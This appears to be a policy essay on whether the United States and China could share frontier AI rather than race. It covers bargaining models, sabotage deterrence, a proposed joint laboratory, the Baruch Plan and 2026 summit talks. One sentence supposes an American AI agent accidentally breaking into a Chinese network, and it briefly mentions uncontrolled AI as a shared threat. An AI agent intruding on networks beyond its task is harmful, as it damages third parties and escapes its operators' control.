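The leader could also share some technology with its rival without the two building the most advanced AI as equals. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few powers would keep the most dangerous technology, and other countries would give up trying to develop it in return for its economic benefits, perhaps through API access.

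Emery-Xu and colleagues expect that a leader unsure of winning the race has reason to want international rules that protect the loser. As it becomes surer of winning, they expect it to want fewer rules, or only rules that keep others out. Aarne and Petrie's inequality gives the same result, because racing is worth more as q rises.

Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager formally modeled the bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. Two states compete to develop a technology that may harm them both. The trailing state gives up work on the dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares some of its discoveries in other areas. When the rewards for being first are high, the states can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

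A simpler calculation shows why the size of the gap might matter. Suppose the bargain is worth 1.2 to the leader, which stays ahead, and 0.5 to its rival. With W = 1.5 and p = 0.1, the leader prefers the bargain to racing if its chance of winning is below 89%, and the rival prefers it if the leader's chance is above 63%. A leader that is too far ahead therefore has no reason to share, while a rival that is nearly level would rather race. If the leader's chance is 80%, it would refuse an equal project but accept this bargain.

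The leader could offer money instead of technology, but the rival might doubt that the payments would continue. If the rival stopped developing AI and fell far behind, the leader could stop paying without fearing that the rival would rejoin the race. Sharing technology keeps the rival able to race again, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its promise but also means the leader's position can never be completely safe.

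It's unclear whether the United States and China are the right distance apart for a bargain. America's lead in models is three or four months, which suggests that China is close enough to refuse a lesser role, but America has seven times as much compute, which suggests that China is further behind. The two governments could easily disagree about the size of the gap, and a bargain is harder to reach if each thinks it is likely to win.

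History offers little support for such a bargain between great powers. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which major powers agreed not to develop a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The major powers did ban biological weapons in the 1970s, but they already had nuclear weapons, which were more useful. Most of the countries that accepted the nuclear bargain were weaker states, some of which relied on a great power for protection. China would be more likely to demand a place among the few powers that keep the technology.

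The bargain also requires the leader to separate safe technology from dangerous technology. That may be harder with AI than with nuclear power, because a model that helps design a medicine may also help design a poison. If a country needs the same chips for its economy and for training advanced AI, it will be reluctant to give them up.

### When both sides can sabotage

A rival that wants neither to share nor to lose could try to stop the leader from winning. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to do this. They describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project.

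Even a modest threat of sabotage could change the leader's decision. In Aarne and Petrie's example, sharing is worth 1, and racing is worth 1.08 to a leader with an 80% chance of winning. If sabotage has more than a 7.4% chance of turning a win into a loss, racing is worth less than sharing, and the leader should share. Sabotage could also start a war, which would make racing worse for both sides.

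A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think sabotage might delay AI but not stop it, since researchers can find better algorithms without enormous data centers. They also worry that a state could wrongly conclude that its rival was close to success and fire missiles at a data center.

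*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), models the United States and China as players in a series of games. In the first, each state chooses once. Their economies would grow fastest if both cooperated, but the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and they end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds destabilising new weapons, repeated choices and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the competition worse.

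States that expect to deal with each other again can often cooperate by threatening to punish cheating. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) suggests that this can work for AI, but mainly while AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime. In its model, the game ends when AGI arrives, so there is no later round in which to punish cheating.

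Abraham and colleagues also show when fear of a catastrophe is enough to change the incentives to race. Two equal countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to develop AGI gets A and the second gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance x < 0.5 of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c.

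With invented values of A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. If c is less than 1.2, both countries accelerate. If c is more than 1.2, neither has a reason to accelerate as long as the other holds back. But if one accelerates, the other should follow, because it will incur c either way and can improve its chance of being first.

A state that is already far ahead gains less by accelerating. If accelerating raised its chance of being first from 80% to 90%, the gain would be 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, so it should keep to the normal pace if c is above 0.6. A large lead can therefore be a reason not to accelerate, as well as a reason not to share.

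Root's last game adds dangers that build up over time, including misuse, AI with the wrong goals, and the spread of the technology to more countries. These dangers could create the conditions for the United States and China to cooperate on nonproliferation. The two countries could keep advanced AI away from other states and terrorists while each withheld its best models from the other.

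## Whether a joint project with a rival could be made to hold

A joint project with China could be worth more to the United States than a race and still fail, because neither government will join if either expects the other to cheat or to leave once it has what it wants. The strongest attempt to solve this problem is *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), by Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston. They propose that the two governments set up the best AI laboratory in the world and share what it makes.

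The laboratory would merge a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one. Goldstein and Salib imagine OpenAI and DeepSeek combining as "OpenSeek". Both governments would put their AI investment into it, and it would offer the highest pay in the field. It would train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions suited to each country's politics and values. In an earlier essay, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), they suggested an American and a Chinese chief executive, with the two countries sharing control and profits equally.

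They prefer this to a disarmament treaty because AI has so many civilian uses. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on housing or hospitals, but one that gives up frontier AI also gives up new medicines and economic growth. They therefore want both countries to get the technology at the same time. Their argument makes four claims:

1. Anyone can copy a model at almost no cost, so either country could give the other its best model for free.
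2. If both countries have the best model, neither can use it to dominate the other, and the main prize for racing disappears.
3. Neither country can trust the other to hand over its best model, but both can trust a joint laboratory that stays ahead of everyone else.
4. The countries can split the compute for running models about equally.

### Free copies and equal access

The first claim is true of the copying itself. The leader would still lose its exclusive use of the model, which Goldstein and Salib see as the purpose of the project. A harder problem is that their plan rules out the cautious ways of sharing. If China had only API access, Washington could cut it off, so China would want the weights. With the weights, it could remove the model's safeguards.

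The second claim assumes that equal AI gives countries equal power, but military strength also depends on how many weapons a country has, and China builds far more ships and drones than the United States. An American official could argue that the present balance of power depends partly on the American lead in AI, so equal access would shift it towards China. A Chinese official could answer that the United States has more nuclear weapons and many more allies. Both could be right, and neither could be sure how the balance would change.

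Equal access would do more to reduce the fear of a sudden defeat. If both countries get each new model on the same day, neither has to worry that the other will attack with a system several generations ahead of its own. This depends on the third claim, that nobody has a better model elsewhere.

### A laboratory that must stay ahead

If the two governments simply promised to share their models, either could hand over an inferior one and keep a better one secret. A joint laboratory would solve this problem only if it had the best models.

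The joint laboratory's first competitors would be American companies, competing openly. Goldstein and Salib propose merging one American developer into the laboratory, which would leave several others outside. They expect government money to give the laboratory the world's largest stock of compute, but Google alone has about a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI. Washington would have to outspend Google, bring it into the project or limit its training runs. Otherwise Google might release a better model, and China would have little reason to stay.

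A secret government project would be harder to deal with, because it could start from the laboratory's own work. Suppose the laboratory finishes a new model every six months, and a hidden team takes each one and improves it for three months. The team would then be ahead half the time. It could use some of the chips its country had received for running models, since many of those chips can also train them. Its researchers could learn everything the laboratory knew while keeping their own best ideas for their government.

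Goldstein and Salib reply that the most powerful systems will probably need large industrial sites, which are hard to hide. They add that inspectors would only have to find models better than the laboratory's, not every model in either country. That would be much easier than policing all AI development, but it would still require a reliable count of chips, and nobody has one for China. The difference between Epoch AI's high and low estimates of the compute smuggled into the country is enough for 13 clusters of 100,000 H100s. Inspections would narrow the range, though the smugglers' customers would have good reason to hide their chips.

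Goldstein and Salib cite the precedent of New START, under which the United States and Russia limited their nuclear weapons and inspected each other's sites. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after it launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib take this as a reason for Washington and Beijing to reduce their other tensions, especially over Taiwan. But the suspension also shows that a war over territory can end cooperation on other matters. When New START broke down, each side still had its own missiles and could watch the other's by satellite. If a joint laboratory broke down, both countries would have its latest model, and the one with more chips or a better hidden team would take the lead.

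### Splitting the chips

The fourth claim would require the most from the leader. Goldstein and Salib want an equal split of compute because a model is of little use to a country that can run only one copy for every 10,000 its rival runs. The actual gap is much smaller but still large. The United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and China has 10%, so an equal split would leave each with 41%. The United States would give up 31 percentage points, more than Google's entire share.

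A milder version would split only the laboratory's own chips. Suppose the United States contributed 16 of its 72 points and China contributed 4 of its 10, and each then got 10 back to run models. The United States would have 66 points and China 16. China would still be far behind, with about a quarter of the American total instead of about a seventh. The United States could also keep all its chips and let China buy new ones until it caught up, but American export controls exist to prevent that.

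Goldstein and Salib's own reasoning makes an equal split harder to defend. They compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. Two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race, but a runner with a 9.5-mile head start might reasonably choose to race.

They add that the AI race may have "momentum", meaning that each step ahead is worth more than the last. In their example, AI that is 5% better than a rival's might bring a country an extra 5% of the world economy, while AI that is 10% better might bring it 20%. The first five points of lead would then bring 5% of the world economy and the next five another 15%, so a country already ahead has the most reason to keep going.

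Goldstein and Salib made this argument in March 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model had made the United States and China look nearly level. The two countries are still fairly close in models but not in compute. If American officials expect their extra chips to produce a longer lead in models, they can accept the whole argument about footraces and still refuse to split the chips. The best reply to those officials is that the extra chips have so far produced a lead of only a few months.

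### The commitment problem

Even a fair division might not last. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war is so costly that some peaceful settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers was the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger may promise not to use its strength later, but the other state has no reason to believe it. Robert Powell argued in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) that this explains many wars, including some that scholars had blamed on other causes. A settlement fails when power will shift so far and so fast that the rising state can't compensate the declining one in advance.

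A joint AI project could fail in the same way without anyone starting a war. In an invented example, AI brings the two countries 100 units of value a year if they work together. If they compete, the leader gets 70, the rival gets 20 and they waste the other 10. Both would therefore gain from a permanent split of 75 to 25.

But suppose the leader shares its methods in the first year and the rival becomes its equal. Each would then get 45 by competing, so from the second year on the rival can insist on at least 45, which leaves the leader with 55 at most.

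The leader would get 700 units over ten years by competing. By joining, it could get at most 100 in the first year and 55 in each of the next nine, or 595 in total, so it refuses. The countries lose 100 units between them because the rival can't commit to accepting 25 a year once it is strong enough to demand 45.

The project would be worth joining for the leader only if it lasted less than three years, because the leader loses another 15 each year after the first. The rival could also pay the leader extra at the start. For a ten-year project, that payment would have to be more than 105, which exceeds everything the project produces in its first year. The rival would still gain, but few governments could pay that much in advance.

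#### The rival's fear

China, by contrast, would worry that after it had sent its best researchers to the laboratory and closed its own frontier program, the United States might seize the data centers just before the project produced a decisive system. China would then be further behind than if it had never joined.

Aarne and Petrie assign a value of 1 to sharing and 1.5 to winning, so whether the leader would keep its promise depends on how likely a seizure is to succeed. If failure were worth nothing, a seizure with an 80% chance of success would be worth 1.2 to the leader, and it would break its promise. If China had half the chips and its own copy of the latest model, the chance might fall to 60%. A seizure would then be worth 0.9, and the leader would stay in the project. The leader gives up more by splitting compute equally than through any other part of the plan, but the equal split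 would also make its promises believable.

Solving one country's problem can make the other's worse. If the United States kept the weights and most of the chips at home, it would lose less if China left, but China would have less protection against a U.S. seizure. Exchanging contributions in stages could protect allies that supply chips, but it would work less well for knowledge, because one new training method might be worth more than everything the leader had shared before. By the last step, when a decisive system was nearly ready, neither government could threaten to withhold future contributions.

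### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. One of its main disagreements with the Soviet Union was over the order of the steps.

The offer began as a report that Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, published that March with a group of advisers under David Lilienthal. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, was one of them. They doubted that inspectors could reliably stop a country from using a civilian nuclear program to make bombs, so they proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would itself own the uranium mines and the dangerous plants.

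The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would be warned and would still have plants of their own. Data centers in both the United States and China could offer similar protection. But a government that seized a nuclear plant would need time to make bombs, while one that seized a data center could use the model almost immediately.

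President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on June 14. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet plan with nearly the opposite order:

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | A treaty creates the Authority and sets punishments that no country can veto | A treaty bans making and using atomic weapons |
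| Next | The Authority takes over mines and plants, with access to every country | Every country destroys its bombs within three months |
| Last | The United States stops making bombs, disposes of the ones it has and hands over its remaining secrets | Every country passes laws against violations within six months, while committees work out controls and scientific exchange |

The American plan would have had the Soviet Union open its territory and give up its own program while the United States still had bombs, whereas under the Soviet plan the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly making some. Baruch said that a country needed "more than words to reassure it" before giving up a winning weapon. The Soviet Union also had good reason to want more than words, because American scientists could build new bombs after the old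 ones were destroyed.

#### The veto and the vote

The Soviet Union expected to lose most votes in a United Nations full of American allies, and without a veto the majority could have authorised a war against it. Acheson and Lilienthal thought Baruch's demand to end the veto on punishments was unnecessary, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, and a veto could not stop them. In December the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, conceded that the veto would not apply to the daily work of inspectors, but he did not give it up for punishments.

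Baruch pressed for a vote before the commission's membership changed at the new year. On December 30 the commission approved the plan 10 to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote meant little because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which vetoed it in the Security Council in June 1948 and tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether a better offer could have succeeded. Barton Bernstein argued in "The Quest for Security" (1974) that neither government was willing to take the risks a deal required. In his view, the American plan would have preserved the American monopoly through a long transition. David Holloway, who used Soviet sources in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), emphasised that Stalin was determined to have a bomb and had ordered an all-out effort in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima.

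Holloway's evidence is hard to dismiss, because Stalin gave that order ten months before Baruch spoke. A compromise on the veto would probably not have changed Stalin's mind. American officials were therefore right to fear a secret Soviet project, which already had the help of spies such as Klaus Fuchs. But Stalin also had reasons to be suspicious. The United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, while the commission was still discussing how to abolish atomic weapons.

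The United States has less to give up today than in 1946, because its models are only months ahead and it has no monopoly. That should make sharing them easier. But checking that a country has disarmed would be harder, because inspectors can look for uranium plants, while no inspection could prove that a government had deleted every copy of a model.

### Russia and the space station

The United States had more success in 1993, when it invited Russia to join its space station. President Reagan had started the project in 1984 and brought in Europe, Canada and Japan. By June 1993 it was so late and expensive that the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling it. That September Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, agreed to combine their countries' plans, and in December the existing partners formally invited Russia.

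Russia was no longer the rival that the Soviet Union had been. Its economy was shrinking, so American officials worried more about what it might sell than what it would gain. They wanted to keep Russian rocket engineers employed so that they would not help countries such as Iran. Two months before the agreement, Russia had also given in to American pressure not to sell India the technology for making rocket engines, though it would still deliver the engines themselves.

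Each country also had something the other needed. Russia had years of experience with people living in orbit but very little money, while NASA had money but no station. NASA agreed to pay Russia $400 million, mostly for flights to the Russian station Mir, and the United States paid for the new station's first module, which a Russian company built.

The International Space Station's design made it hard for either country to take the benefits and leave. The Russian section has the main engines that keep the station in orbit, and the American section provides most of the electricity. The countries could build their modules separately as long as the connections fitted, so they didn't have to share many of their secrets. A jointly built AI model would be much easier to leave with, because each member could take home a complete working copy.

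The partnership on the International Space Station still caused problems for the United States. Russia delivered its main living module about two years late, and NASA paid for a substitute in case it never arrived. Between 2011 and 2020, only Russian spacecraft could carry American astronauts to the station. Even so, the two countries kept working together there after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so this kind of mutual dependence can survive very bad relations.

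Yet the United States has not made China the same offer. In 2011 Congress barred NASA from working directly with the Chinese government without special permission. Washington accepted Russia as a partner when it was a weakened former rival, but excluded China, a rising one, from much the same work. China's position in AI today is closer to its position in 2011 than to Russia's in 1993.

### Belfield's objection and the replies

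Belfield considers a joint US–China project "neither feasible nor desirable". Adversaries have worked together on the space station, at CERN and on the fusion reactor ITER, but Belfield argues that these are mainly scientific projects with few military uses, whereas frontier AI could change which countries are powerful. Even if an allied project eventually absorbed the other Western developers, Belfield would keep adversaries out because the risk of espionage and theft would be too high.

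Goldstein and Salib have a partial reply. They argue that the kind of leak that hurts competing companies, such as researchers sharing secrets at Silicon Valley parties, would be useful between two countries that wanted to advance together. This is true of the laboratory's own methods, but not of the other things Chinese staff might learn there, such as how American companies design chips or how the government protects its networks.

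Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. If the accusation is correct, a joint laboratory would give China less than it seems to, because China is already taking some of the same technology. But the theft would also make American officials doubt that China would take only what the two countries had agreed to share.

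Goldstein and Salib also think that a common danger can change what is feasible. They recall that in 1985 Reagan asked the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, whether their countries could put their differences aside if aliens invaded, and Gorbachev agreed that they could. An AI system that nobody controls would threaten both countries, as the aliens would. The comparison fits much less well if one government controls the AI, because that government would then be part of the threat to the other.

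Belfield's alternative is to let China inspect an allied project without joining it. The project would grow one training run at a time, so outsiders could track its size and would have less reason to fear a second project of the same scale. Inspectors could use cryptographic methods to confirm facts about a training run without seeing the model. Belfield models this on the START nuclear treaties, which let two countries that distrusted each other check each other's arsenals.

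This would avoid most of the commitment problem, because the United States would not hand over any methods. But China would get reassurance instead of technology, and the allies would still deny it the best chips, so China might well prefer to race. MacAskill's plan for Forethought is slightly more generous, since it leaves open the possibility of China joining later.

The joint laboratory would also need inspections good enough to detect a secret project with a better model. If the two countries had such inspections, they could probably also enforce a treaty limiting how far each advanced AI on its own. The leader might then prefer the treaty, which would let it keep its models and chips. Neither side of this debate fully addresses this weakness.

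### Where the two governments stand

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but not to build it together. Officials from the Biden administration met Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed on a new round of AI safety talks in Beijing in May 2026. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials valued the talks for what they could reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. The chance to gather such information gives the United States little reason to trust China.

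The first session took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry called it the countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time.

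#### The September summit

Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On September 25, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) said that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a list of outcomes that included a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The Chinese version was nearly the same. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The main differences are that the White House called the technology "super intelligence" and promised the next meeting "by" November, while Beijing called it AI and promised the meeting "in" November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reports that the two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

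Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for it or what each government would have to tell the other. For example, if an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese network, nothing in the published texts would clearly oblige Washington to report it.

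#### Shenzhen and after

On November 11, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the new dialogue was under way. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

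The next day Bessent described a more specific result. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be able to launch major military operations by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that more than a week later neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

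A leader gives up very little by making such a promise. The United States can still build better models than China's and use them in its armed forces, as long as a person approves the major decisions. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

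American chip policy moved further from pooling in the same week. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese customers rent in foreign data centers. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under license was still Nvidia's H200, which AsiaOne described as second-tier. Goldstein and Salib's proposed laboratory would require the United States to supply China with chips until the two countries could run about the same number of copies of a model.

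Several smaller steps would probably have to come first, such as exchanging safety test results, letting inspectors count chips, or agreeing on a limit for training runs. The governments have announced none of these. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs appear to be the main unfinished business. They also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", which could cover AI, though Xinhua did not say it would.
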